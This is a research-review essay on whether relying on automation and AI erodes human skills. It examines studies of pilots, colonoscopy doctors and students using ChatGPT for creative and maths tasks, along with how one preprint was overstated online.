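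Continuing to practise a skill after becoming competent at it, which psychologists call overlearning, may also protect it. A 1992 meta-analysis by Driskell and colleagues found a moderate benefit of 0.63 standard deviations. Arthur and colleagues found little sign of a benefit, but 87% of the studies they analysed did not report enough to show how much overlearning took place. Tatel thinks the protection may come instead from practising until a skill is automatic, which few trainees do outside simple, heavily drilled tasks such as assembling a rifle. A writer with twenty years' experience has practised far more than most people in these studies, and may have made some parts of writing automatic.

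People also relearn skills faster than they first learn them. In a 1906 experiment, a researcher named Swift practised typing for 50 days, stopped for just over two years, and then retrained for 11 days. Another early researcher retested his own typing after 25 years without practice and again after 50, when he was over 80. In these early studies, people usually did worse at first after a long break but relearned the skill in less time than they had taken to learn it. A novelist's bad first chapter after ten years away would therefore be a poor guide to what they could write six months later.

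None of the tasks on Tatel's list involves coming up with anything new. The list includes dance and blindfolded drawing, but the researchers scored only speed, accuracy or both. Tatel left out six studies of music because there were too few to analyse. The tasks Tatel mentions from the 1998 analysis, such as typing, mazes and a simulated lunar landing, are not creative either. These meta-analyses support the premise for skills in general, but they don't show whether people get worse at coming up with their own ideas when they stop doing it.

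### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why automation can be a problem even for people who keep their jobs. Her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation" was mainly about the operators of automated industrial plants. Designers automate a plant partly because they think people are unreliable, but they still leave people to do whatever they could not automate, which usually includes watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

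To take over, an operator must be able to control the plant by hand and know what state it is in. Someone who spends most shifts watching a screen gets little practice at manual control and may lose track of what the plant is doing. The operator also has to take over when something unusual has happened, which is when the job demands the most skill. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators so rarely practise.

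She also pointed out that the first people to supervise automated plants had learned to run them by hand. Their employers were relying on skills that these supervisors could lose and the next generation would never acquire.

Creative work has a similar problem. A novelist who relies on a chatbot for routine chapters may still have to write the difficult ones alone, with less recent practice.

### Airline pilots with the automation switched off

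In the 1970s, Mengelkoch and colleagues trained people to fly by instruments and tested them again after four months without flying. The trainees could still handle the controls well, but they had become much worse at remembering procedures and keeping track of where they were.

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, looked for the same pattern in airline pilots who flew regularly but left much of the work to automation. They recruited 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots who averaged almost 18,000 flight hours. All 16 had considerable training in flying by hand without electronic guidance, but only two still practised it at least sometimes.

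Each pilot spent about five hours in a full flight simulator. The researchers tested manual flying skills by varying how much automation the pilots could use. On some stretches the autopilot flew the plane, on others the pilots held the controls while a display showed them which way to steer, and on others they had only the basic instruments. A second pilot carried out routine requests but gave no advice.

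Casner and colleagues described the pilots' hand-flying skills as somewhat rusty but largely intact. As the pilots descended towards the airport with only the basic instruments, they strayed from the assigned course in 1 of 48 cases, the speed in 7 and the altitude in 5. With the autopilot on, the figures were 0, 4 and 1, and the differences were not statistically significant. The pilots had more trouble when they had to abandon a landing and climb away. In one of the two hand-flown conditions, they missed the assigned speed in 12 of 32 cases.

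To test navigation, the researchers took away the flight management computer, which stores the whole route and tracks the plane's progress along it. The pilots had to use radio beacons and paper charts instead, which none of them still practised:

| Task | Pilots who made a significant error (out of 16) |
|---|---|
| Tune in a radio beacon | 1 |
| Fly to the beacon | 1 |
| Follow the final approach course | 4 |
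| Identify the point for abandoning the landing | 7 |
| Stay above the minimum altitude | 3 |
| Fly the correct heading after abandoning the landing | 6 |

Only one pilot made no navigation errors. Nearly all of them could still work the radio equipment, but they made mistakes when they had to check the chart, work out where they were and decide what came next. Casner told Inside Science that building and updating this mental picture of the flight is "flat-out intellectual work".

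Finally, the researchers made instruments fail without the usual warnings. The pilots almost always noticed that something was wrong, but many did not investigate. When one altimeter gave a false reading, five of the 16 pilots never checked it against the others, and all five strayed from their altitude. When every airspeed reading was wrong, 15 of the 16 slowed enough to trigger the stall warning, and eight triggered it at least four times.

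About every two minutes, except during the instrument failures, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots can keep their mental skills by closely following what the automation does, and lose them if they spend the time it frees thinking about something else. That is plausible, but inattentive people may be worse at navigating whether or not they have used automation for years.

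We also cannot tell from the study how much the pilots had declined, because the researchers had no earlier scores for them and did not test similar pilots who had never used the automation. Navigating by beacon and chart may always have produced more errors than holding a course by hand. But the results fit the older experiment, in which the same kinds of skill faded over four months. Together, the two studies make it fairly likely that automation had weakened these pilots' ability to navigate unaided.

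### Doctors looking for adenomas

An adenoma is a growth in the bowel that can turn into cancer. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas with a camera on a flexible tube and removes any they find. Hospitals judge doctors partly by their adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four centres in Poland. The doctors averaged nearly 28 years' experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the centres introduced AI that marks suspected growths on the screen. It ran only on some days, so the doctors still did many examinations without it.

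In the three months before the AI arrived, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations, or 28.4%. In the three months afterwards, they found adenomas in 145 of the 648 examinations they did without the AI, or 22.4%. The rate fell by six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for patients' age and sex made almost no difference. However, the doctors found about as many advanced adenomas per examination as before.

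The study compared the same doctors' unassisted performance before and after they began to use AI. It included no similar centres that continued without AI over the same months, so the fall may have had another cause. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022. The four centres used the spare capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. These patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have spent less time on each patient. Budzyń and colleagues did not know why 37% of the patients had come for a colonoscopy, or how long the doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when doctors do most of their looking.

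Chance may have exaggerated the fall too. A centre that happens to see many patients with adenomas in one quarter will probably see fewer in the next, a tendency that statisticians call regression to the mean. Counts in the article give these detection rates for examinations without AI:

| Centre | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% |
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% |
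| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% |

The two centres with the highest initial adenoma detection rates had the largest declines, as expected from regression to the mean. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge this possible explanation, but also suggest that doctors who initially found few adenomas had less skill to lose. In the Science Media Centre's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, also warned against concluding that AI alone caused a loss of skill.

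The doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with AI, slightly below their unaided rate of 28.4% before the AI arrived, though that difference could be chance. This is puzzling because a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials found that AI raises detection by about eight percentage points. If only the doctors' unaided skill had changed, we might expect the rate with AI to be above 28.4%. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, which would lower the rate with and without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that the trials overstate the benefits of AI, because using it had already made doctors in those trials worse at unaided examinations.

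Even if the AI did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Budzyń and colleagues suppose that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused when they work without it. They cite an experiment on breast cancer screening in which people detected less when they expected AI support. Similarly, a doctor used to waiting for a box to appear on the screen might look less carefully on a day without AI. Researchers could test this by removing the AI permanently and measuring how quickly detection recovers. Recovery within days would suggest that the doctors had been paying less attention, while recovery over months would look more like relearning.

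The October 2025 editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, however, describes a longer study that found no decline in unaided detection. Okumura and colleagues followed doctors at a single centre for three years after it introduced AI, using more than 4,700 matched examinations. Doctors whose detection rate started at 25% or higher got better at working without AI, while the others neither improved nor declined.

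The editorial attributes the improvement to AI helping good doctors refine the way they search, but the doctors may have improved because they had three more years of experience. People who had developed the AI took part in the study, which is another reason for caution. The editorial also says that the decline in Poland was greatest among less experienced doctors, but all 19 doctors in the Polish study were highly experienced.

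I would not conclude from either study that AI generally makes doctors worse or better at finding adenomas without it. The Polish study had more centres, but it lasted only months and coincided with a major change in who was having colonoscopies. Okumura and colleagues' study lasted much longer, which makes it more informative about gradual loss of skill, but it took place at one centre. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor would work for a period with AI and a period without it, in random order.

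### Which parts of creative work are like flying by hand?

Creative work also combines well-drilled skills with judgement. The closest parallels are these:

| Skill in the cockpit or clinic | Similar skill in creative work | What happened to pilots or doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Holding a course by hand | Controlling a brush, playing scales, typing | Mostly kept it |
| Tracking position and choosing the next step | Knowing where a plot stands and what the next chapter must do | Made frequent errors without the computer |
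| Investigating a strange instrument reading | Working out why a chapter is dull | Noticed problems but often failed to investigate |
| Spotting an adenoma | Spotting a cliché or a promising accident | Conflicting results |

If these parallels hold, which tasks people hand over matters more than how many. A novelist who plans a book and dictates it to software stops typing, but could probably still type well enough years later. A novelist who types every sentence but takes the plot from a chatbot is at greater risk of losing an important skill, the ability to plot.

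Writing sentences takes both routine skill and judgement. An experienced writer produces grammatical sentences almost without thinking, as a pilot holds a heading, but choosing a detail that makes a character believable takes judgement every time. Someone who lets AI write all their prose might therefore keep their grammar and lose some of their ability to choose such details, although none of these studies tested anything similar.

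Nothing in the work of pilots and doctors closely resembles producing many different ideas. A navigator works out a position that is either right or wrong, and a doctor looks for a growth that is already there. Both tasks are closer to convergent thinking than to the divergent thinking needed to invent ten possible endings for a story.

The clear standards in these jobs also make a loss of skill easier to notice. A pilot who drifts 300 feet from the assigned altitude hears an alert, and a laboratory can confirm whether a growth was an adenoma. A writer whose plots have become more predictable may not be told for years. But a writer who has lost skill can usually take a few months to relearn it, whereas a pilot has to navigate well within minutes of the computer failing.

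The machines also differ in how much of the work they do. An autopilot follows a route the pilot has chosen, and the colonoscopy AI marks growths that the doctor's camera has already brought into view. A chatbot can write the whole story, so it can take away much more practice. It can also show writers techniques they would not have thought of, and some may learn from these, as the better doctors, in the editorial's view, learned from their AI. The evidence from pilots and doctors does not show which effect would be larger.

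We can also learn little about beginners from this evidence. All 16 pilots had trained to fly by hand, and all 19 doctors had spent years finding adenomas without AI. Casner and colleagues warn that their reassuring result about hand-flying skills may not apply if airlines cut back on that early training. A student who has used a chatbot since their first short story may have no well-practiced skills to fall back on.

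## A week of creative tasks with ChatGPT, then none

*When ChatGPT is gone* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) tested creative work, which pilots and doctors rarely have to do. The researchers gave students creative tasks every day for a week, let half of them use ChatGPT in the middle of the week, and then took it away. The results suggest that former users' ideas may have stayed unusually similar to one another. They don't show that ChatGPT permanently damages creativity, although the preprint went viral in 2026 as proof that it does.

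### Seven days in the lab

The 61 students had an average age of about 22 and came from 31 majors. The researchers randomly assigned 31 of them to a ChatGPT group and 30 to a control group. Everyone worked alone on day 1, which showed how the groups compared at the start. On days 2 to 6, the ChatGPT group worked with ChatGPT 4.0 while the control group continued alone. Everyone worked alone again on day 7, and did one more task without AI about a month later (day 30 in the preprint).

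Students did two tasks on each day in the lab. One was a three-minute Alternative Uses Test on an everyday object such as a pen. The other, which had no time limit, was to propose new features for a company's product, such as virtual-reality glasses. The follow-up on day 30 had only an Alternative Uses Test, on a sponge.

Two raters scored every idea on the Alternative Uses Test for novelty and usefulness, and the researchers added up each student's scores. A long list of ideas could therefore score higher than a short list of better ones. Two other raters, with product development experience, scored the product proposals. None of the raters knew what the study was about or who had used ChatGPT.

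Unlike the studies of pilots and colonoscopies, this experiment had both a test beforehand and a comparison group that never got the help.

### The advantage disappears

These are the average novelty scores on the Alternative Uses Test. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the groups really did not differ:

| Day | ChatGPT group | Control group | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
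| 1 (no AI) | 8.78 | 7.50 | 0.373 |
| 2 | 41.55 | 30.77 | 0.031 |
| 3 | 40.58 | 28.37 | 0.012 |
| 4 | 35.32 | 17.17 | 0.001 |
| 5 | 41.44 | 18.17 | below 0.001 |
| 6 | 39.84 | 14.80 | below 0.001 |
| 7 (no AI) | 17.60 | 13.02 | 0.053 |

The control group's scores vary from day to day, probably because some objects are easier to find odd uses for than others. Comparing the two groups on the same day is therefore safer than comparing one group with itself on different days.

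Liu and colleagues describe a "sharp decrease" in the ChatGPT group's thinking on day 7, but the group had ChatGPT's help when it scored 39.84 on day 6. On day 7, the group was still slightly ahead of the control group, though it had lost nearly all of its advantage.

The former ChatGPT users returned to the level of the control group, similar people who had never had its help. If their skills had decayed, they would have fallen below that level.

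The evidence against a loss of novelty is stronger than the p-value of 0.053 might suggest. The 95% confidence interval runs from almost exactly zero to about 9 points in the former users' favour, which nearly rules out a loss. The result for usefulness is much less clear. Former users scored 26.73 and the control group 27.27, and the interval runs from about 8 points below the control group to 7 points above it. These figures are compatible with former users having lost a quarter of their score.

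On the product task, former users had higher averages on all five scores on day 7. According to the preprint's text, none of the day-7 differences was significant, but one of its tables gives a p-value of 0.021 for the former users' higher score on the usefulness of their proposals.

These students were already slightly ahead on all seven of these scores on day 1, before any of them had used ChatGPT. The researchers also ran so many tests that one or two would probably come out significant by chance. The results therefore don't show that ChatGPT taught the students anything.

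The experiment also included a small test of how well students judged their own ideas. After each Alternative Uses Test in the lab, students picked the idea they thought was their most creative, and the researchers measured how far its score fell below that student's highest score. If Gupta and Shabista's hypothesis is right, people who let AI produce their ideas will become worse at picking their best ones. On day 7, the former ChatGPT users' picks fell short by 1.03 points for novelty and the control group's by 0.97, which is practically the same.

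### How much practice did they miss?

The ChatGPT group missed very little unaided practice: 15 minutes of listing uses, spread over five sessions, and five product problems. Most students presumably did more unaided thinking than that in their ordinary coursework. Liu and colleagues designed the week to make students dependent on ChatGPT but did not measure whether the students became dependent.

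The experiment was also small. With about 30 people per group, a difference must be at least 0.7 standard deviations for researchers to have an 80% chance of detecting it. That is more than ten times the loss after one week in the toy model of skill decay.

So these results count against a large and immediate drop in creative ability after a few days with ChatGPT, but not against slow decay.

### Two accounts of day 30

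The preprint's results from a month later are inconsistent. According to the text, the groups did not differ significantly in novelty, usefulness or flexibility. One table gives average novelty scores of 2.56 for the former ChatGPT users and 2.40 for the control group, a difference of 0.16, but another table has the former users ahead by 3.69 points, with a p-value of 0.038.

The most likely explanation is that the small numbers are averages per idea, while the test used each student's total, as on the other days. If the former users listed 5.35 ideas each and the control group 4.17, the totals would differ by 3.69 for novelty and about 6.26 for usefulness, exactly as in the second table. Those counts are also close to the flexibility scores in the first table, 5.39 and 4.27, which count the different kinds of use.

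If this is right, the two groups' ideas were about equally good on average, and the former ChatGPT users listed roughly one more idea each. That extra idea could easily be luck, since these students had also listed more kinds of use on day 1. Either way, there is no sign of a decline.

### Measuring similarity

Liu and colleagues were more worried about homogenisation. They measured it with Sentence-BERT, a language model that turns a piece of text into a long list of numbers called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The researchers then calculated the cosine similarity of two texts, A and B:

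similarity = (A · B) / (length of A × length of B)

To get A · B, multiply the first number in A by the first in B, the second by the second, and so on, and add up the results. The length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers.

Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose the embedding of "use the sponge as a paint stamp" is (3, 4) and the embedding of "print patterns with it" is (4, 3). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives 12 + 12 = 24. Both vectors have a length of 5, so the similarity is 24/(5 × 5), or 0.96. If "use it as a doorstop" were (4, −3), its similarity to the paint stamp idea would be 0.

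The average similarity within each group on the Alternative Uses Test was as follows. The last two columns come from a different method, in which the researchers plotted the answers on a two-dimensional map and drew an ellipse around each group's. A smaller ellipse means less variety:

| Day | Similarity, ChatGPT group | Similarity, control group | Ellipse, ChatGPT group | Ellipse, control group |
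|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| 6 | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| 7 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 30 | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.23 |

The students' answers clearly became more alike while they had ChatGPT. Most of this effect disappeared on day 7, when the gap in similarity fell from 0.15 to 0.03 and the ellipses were the same size. On day 30 the gap was 0.06, for which Liu and colleagues report a p-value of 0.001 or less. The former users' answers also shared more identical strings of characters that day.

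### Did the similarity really last?

The p-value for day 30 is probably too small. A group of 31 people contains 465 pairs, and each person belongs to 30 of them. If one student writes the most obvious uses for a sponge, that raises the similarity of all 30 of that student's pairs. An ordinary significance test treats the pairs as independent, as if the study had hundreds of participants. The preprint doesn't describe any correction for this.

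One remedy is a permutation test. The researchers would shuffle the labels "ChatGPT" and "control" among the 61 students thousands of times and recalculate the gap after each shuffle. If the shuffles often produced a gap of 0.06 or more, chance could easily explain the real one.

It is also odd that the gap was larger after a month than after a day, because an effect of using ChatGPT should fade or at most stay the same. The simplest explanation is noise, since each figure depends on a single object. In the control group alone, average similarity varied between 0.30 and 0.48 depending on the day's object. With a different object on day 30, such as a paper clip, former users' answers might have been no more alike than the control group's.

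If the effect is real, memory could explain it. If ChatGPT suggested on several days that students could use the object as a stamp for printing patterns, a few of them might remember this a month later and apply it to the sponge. Their answers would be more alike because they had learned a trick, not because they had lost an ability. Students might also have picked up ChatGPT's phrasing, which could raise the similarity scores even if their ideas were different.

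Researchers can separate wording from content when they measure how similar ideas are. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) compared product ideas from people with ideas from GPT-4 and found that GPT-4's were more like one another. After the researchers rewrote all of the ideas in the same style, 80% of the gap remained, so most of it came from their content. Nobody seems to have done this with the sponge answers.

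Liu and colleagues write that former users went on producing "AI-like responses". Their measures can't establish this, because they compare students' answers only with other students' answers, not with ChatGPT's. A direct test would be to ask ChatGPT for uses for a sponge and check whether its list was closer to the former users' lists than to the control group's.

### Would lasting similarity be a loss of ability?

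Homogenisation doesn't necessarily mean that people have lost creative ability. The blogger maroffo (2026) points out in *The word permanent isnt in the paper* that homogenisation describes a group. Each member may be as capable as before, or more so.

The usual originality score depends on what other people write, so someone who starts to have the same ideas as everyone else will score lower, even if the ideas come as easily as ever. The raters in this experiment may have missed this kind of loss because they judged novelty for themselves.

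PsyPost's *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* quotes the creativity researchers Alwin de Rooij and Michael Mose Biskjaer on the worry that benefits to individuals might come at the expense of collective creativity.

*Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues, 2026) examines how this happens while people are using AI. In one task, participants explained why the stars might be disappearing one by one. One person suggested that aliens were draining the stars' energy, and another that the world is an illusion whose artist is erasing the stars. Three sample answers from the AI all involved dark matter. As more people used the AI, the average quality of the answers rose and their variety fell. Variety fell less when people contributed to the answers than when they copied the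 AI's.

The same paper has a formula for the diversity of a whole population. If a fraction x of people use AI, then two people picked at random are both non-users with probability (1 − x)², both users with probability x², and one of each with probability 2x(1 − x). So:

diversity = (1 − x)² × diversity among non-users + x² × diversity among users + 2x(1 − x) × average difference between a user and a non-user

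We can apply this to the students on day 30, taking diversity as one minus similarity. Diversity was 0.67 in the control group and 0.61 among the former ChatGPT users. Suppose a population is half former users and half non-users. If the average difference between a former user and a non-user were 0.64, the population's diversity would also be 0.64, a small loss from 0.67. If that difference were 0.70, because the former users had moved towards ideas that non-users rarely have, the population's diversity would be 0.67, the same as if nobody had used ChatGPT. Liu and colleagues do not report this difference, so we can't tell how much variety the students lost overall, if any.

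### How the study became proof of permanent damage

In 2026 a post on X told people who had used ChatGPT for writing or brainstorming in the last six months that their creative ability "may already be permanently damaged". The figures it cited as evidence (3,302 ideas, 61 people and 30 days of tracking) all come from the preprint.

Maroffo traced the claim that the effect "doesn't reverse" to an unrelated trial by Barcaui, which tested memory, not creativity. In that trial, students who had studied with ChatGPT remembered less of the material 45 days later. The post had combined the two studies into one experiment.

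Some news coverage also overstated the finding. Pulse Nigeria ran the headline *Using ChatGPT Could Permanently Damage Your Creativity, New Study Claims*, although the article correctly reports that the students' scores fell back to baseline. The essayist Baskan noted in *Does AI Undermine Human Creativity?* that the viral claim was much stronger than the study's finding.

The researchers are partly to blame, because they write in their abstract that ChatGPT "boxes human creative capability in the long run". Five days of use and one follow-up can't establish that. They also warn of "skill degradation", although their scores show none.

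Some of the corrections went too far the other way. gentic.news' *Viral AI Creativity Study Misinterpreted* (2026), an AI-generated article, quotes the professor Ethan Mollick as saying that the study was underpowered and found no drop in creativity at 30 days. He is right on both points. He added that the ChatGPT group was still significantly higher at the end, which is true of novelty in one table but contradicts the preprint's text. The article then suggests that AI might produce a lasting improvement in creativity, and wrongly says the students used ChatGPT for a month. A study of 61 people is too small to establish either lasting benefit or lasting harm.

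### The journal version and the need for a replication

The same four researchers have since published an extended version, "Creative Scar without Generative AI", in the journal *Technology in Society*. Nguyen and colleagues cite it as evidence that homogenisation persists after people stop using AI. The word "scar" suggests an injury, which may fit the preprint's finding on similarity but is a poor description of its creativity scores.

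No independent team appears to have repeated the experiment. Researchers in Toronto also studied how similar people's ideas were after AI help ended, but the help in their study lasted a much shorter time.

A good replication would use several objects at the follow-up instead of one, and far more people. Researchers would need roughly 175 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a loss of 0.3 standard deviations, which is about as much as people typically gain from a creativity course. The experiment would also have to run for much longer than a week.

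## Brief AI help, then none: ideas, word puzzles and arithmetic

The week-long ChatGPT experiment was too small to rule out a modest loss of creative ability. Kumar, Jordan and colleagues at the University of Toronto (2025) tested many more people, 1,100 in total, but any AI help lasted only a few minutes. *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* reports their two experiments, one on producing ideas and one on solving word puzzles. In both, people who had received advice from an AI later did worse alone than people who had never had any help. People who had received finished ideas or answers did not do significantly worse.

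### Unusual uses for a tyre

The ideas experiment had 460 participants, who took the Alternative Uses Test online. They had two minutes each to list uses for three everyday objects, such as a tyre or a table. Then they played the video game Snake for a minute, to take their minds off the task, and listed uses for a fourth object alone. For the first three objects, the researchers randomly assigned them to one of three conditions:

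- Some people saw seven uses for the object from GPT-4o and were free to copy them.
- Some saw seven strategies from GPT-4o for finding uses. These followed SCAMPER, a brainstorming checklist that tells people to substitute, combine, adapt and so on.
- The control group saw nothing.

A language model trained on human ratings scored the originality of each idea from 1 to 5.

GPT-4o's ideas averaged 3.25, nearly half a point more than the ideas people submitted after seeing them. People also submitted about five ideas per object after seeing seven, so they evidently did not just copy the list. While the help lasted, the three groups did not differ significantly in originality.

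Originality did differ when everyone worked alone:

| Comparison on the fourth object | Result | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Strategies against no AI | Less original after strategies | 0.009 |
| Ready-made ideas against no AI | No significant difference | 1.000 |
| Strategies against ready-made ideas | No significant difference | 0.126 |

There was no sign of a loss after ready-made ideas, but the experiment could have missed a small one. The p-value of 1.000 doesn't prove that ready-made ideas did no harm, because it was corrected for making three comparisons. The correction multiplies each p-value by three and caps the result at 1, so the original p-value could have been anything from a third upwards.

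Working alone, people who had seen strategies listed as many ideas as everyone else, but each person's ideas were more similar to one another than in the control group (p = 0.017). Different people's lists were also more alike. Kumar and colleagues describe this as homogenisation that persists after people stop using AI. It had persisted for only about a minute when it was measured, so we can't tell from this experiment whether it lasts.

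### Answers and advice for word puzzles

The other experiment had 640 participants and used the Remote Associates Test, in which people look for a word that links three others. They had a minute for each of three puzzles, played Snake, and then did two more puzzles alone. During the first three, some people saw GPT-4o's answer. Others saw a list of words associated with each puzzle word and were encouraged to find the link themselves. If the puzzle was *shelf*, *log* and *worm*, the list for *log* might have included *cabin* and *fire*. The control group again had no help.

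People who saw the answers did better than the others while they had them. Once everyone worked alone, their accuracy did not differ significantly from the control group's (p = 0.682), but the people who had received guidance scored 10.6 percentage points below the control group (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 18.6). At two puzzles per person, that is about one fewer solved for every five people.

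The interval is probably a little too narrow. The published statistics imply about 1,260 observations from about 630 people, so the analysis seems to have treated each person's two puzzles as independent, but someone who solves one puzzle is more likely to solve the next. With a correlation of 0.3 between the two, the interval would run from about 1.5 to 19.7 points. It would include zero only if the correlation were nearly 0.8, which is implausible for two short puzzles, so I think the loss after guidance is probably real.

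Guidance also seems to have lowered people's confidence in their creativity. Before and after the experiment, participants estimated what percentage of people they were more creative than. The average estimate fell in all three groups, but it fell more than twice as far after guidance as without AI.

### Why missed practice is a poor explanation

According to the erosion argument, people lose creative ability because they miss practice. Answers to the word puzzles should then have done more harm than guidance, because people who saw the answers could copy all three solutions, while those who received guidance still had to find the link themselves. However, the clear loss came after guidance.

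People also missed very little practice. In the toy model of skill decay, practising half as much for ten minutes would lower skill by about a thousandth of a point out of 100. Real skills may fade faster, but it is hard to believe that people's ability to connect words suffered lasting damage in the time it takes to do three puzzles.

The ideas experiment is a weaker test of the argument. People who saw ready-made ideas still came up with many of their own, so they may have missed little practice. We don't know how they would have done if they had let GPT-4o generate all the ideas.

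There is fairly good evidence that people did worse after advice than without AI, but only suggestive evidence that advice did more harm than finished answers. The direct comparison between advice and answers fell short of significance in both experiments (p = 0.126 for ideas and 0.064 for puzzles).

### Interference, fatigue and long-winded advice

Kumar and colleagues offer several explanations for the loss, and most of them have nothing to do with disuse.

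One possible explanation is that the advice interfered with people's own thinking. The solution to a word puzzle often comes in a flash of insight. Someone who is still listing associations for every word, as the guidance did, may be less likely to have one and may run out of time. Someone working through a half-remembered checklist may produce several variations on one idea, which would explain why the lists became less varied. Creativity courses often teach checklists like this one, and people who take them usually score a little higher afterwards, so the strategies might have helped if people had spent longer learning them.

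Fatigue is another possible explanation. Reading advice and applying it within a minute or two is hard work, and people who had received guidance rated the final puzzles harder than the other groups did. But fatigue doesn't fit the ideas experiment as well, because tired people would presumably have listed fewer ideas.

In the puzzle experiment, the guidance was also much longer than a one-word answer, so its length may have mattered more than its content. A follow-up experiment could test this by giving another group an equally long text unrelated to the puzzle.

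People who had been getting the answers lost more help than people who had been getting lists of associated words, but they did not do significantly worse than the control group. This is evidence against the explanation closest to the erosion argument, that people came to depend on the lists and struggled without them.

Neither experiment included a group that got its advice from a person or a book, so it is unclear whether it mattered that the advice came from AI. The harm may come from any brief advice that people have no time to absorb, and they might have done just as badly after reading the same strategies on a printed card.

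### One session of designing with AI

In *Decoupling of Usefulness and Novelty*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people, mostly design students and recent graduates, a more realistic creative task, which was to design social media advertisements for a research group. Each person did one 25-minute session with ChatGPT's image generator and one without it, and the researchers varied the order. After each session, everyone took an Alternative Uses Test and spent three minutes solving anagrams, such as turning *lamp* into *palm*.

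The designers did about equally well on both tests whether or not they had just used AI. Their mood and confidence in their ability did not differ significantly either. There was no sign of a general loss, though 36 people are too few to rule out a small effect.

The 12 people who had never designed with generative AI listed an average of 14.3 uses after designing with it, compared with 12.5 after designing without it, and their uses were also of more kinds. The other 24 people showed no significant difference. Fu and colleagues suggest that AI gives newcomers a boost that fades as they get used to it.

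I would not put much weight on this finding. Nobody followed the newcomers to see whether the boost faded, and the experienced users may have differed from them in other ways. The researchers also measured eight outcomes and divided people by native language as well as by experience with AI. That makes 32 comparisons within subgroups, of which one or two would probably be significant by chance. If the boost is real, trying a new tool may simply have put people in a playful mood.

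Members of the research group and online volunteers, who did not know which advertisements had involved AI, rated the AI-supported ones as more creative and more unconventional but no more useful. So AI changed the advertisements but did not measurably change the designers' scores on creativity tests just afterwards.

### Giving up on fractions

Studies of other skills have found clearer losses after brief AI help. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three experiments with 1,222 people. (This is a different team from the one behind the week-long ChatGPT experiment.) Two of the experiments used fractions, with problems such as:

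(7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6

The answer is 5/16. People in the AI group could consult OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar. The model already had the solution and would give it to anyone who typed "answer?". After about ten minutes the sidebar disappeared without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. They could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on getting answers right. The third experiment used the same design with reading comprehension questions.

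These are the results on the last three problems:

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved, after AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

All of these differences were statistically significant except the difference in skipping in the improved fractions experiment.

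The first experiment exaggerates the harm. The researchers excluded people who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but anyone in the AI group could pass that test by copying the AI's answers. So they dropped 43 of 163 people from the control group and only 6 of 191 from the AI group, which left a control group that was better at fractions. The second experiment avoided this bias by testing everyone before the AI appeared, and the gap between the groups shrank from 17 percentage points to 6.

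Skipping explains only part of the gap. Of the problems they attempted, former AI users solved about 71% in the first experiment and 79% in the second, compared with 83% for the control group in both. Former AI users therefore seem to have been both less willing to try and somewhat less accurate when they did, perhaps because they made less effort or had learned less from the earlier problems.

Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so working alone feels like more effort than before. That is plausible, but people may also have been annoyed at suddenly losing a tool, and they had no financial reason to keep trying. Repeating the experiment with a payment for each correct answer would be useful. If the gap disappeared, motivation would be the likely cause.

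In the improved fractions experiment, the harm seemed to depend on how people used the AI. The 61% who said they mainly used it to get answers later solved 65% of the problems alone, while the 27% who used it for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the control group. The remaining 12%, who said they had not used the AI at all, solved 89%, 12 points more than the control group, which had also worked unaided. They were probably more able or more motivated to begin with, even though the groups had similar scores on the easy test at the start. The people who asked for hints may have been too, so we can't conclude that asking for hints protected them.

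### A tutor that gives hints

In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested whether hints are better than answers by choosing which kind of help each class received. Nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey took part. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a mathematics topic, the students practised, and then they took a closed-book exam on very similar problems. During practice, some classes used an ordinary chat interface to OpenAI's GPT-4, others used a version that gave hints without revealing the answer, and the rest had only their books and notes.

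An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, includes the average score without AI and the estimated effect of each tool. Together they give:

| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes only | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| Ordinary chat | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| Hint-giving tutor | 64.5% | 31.7% |

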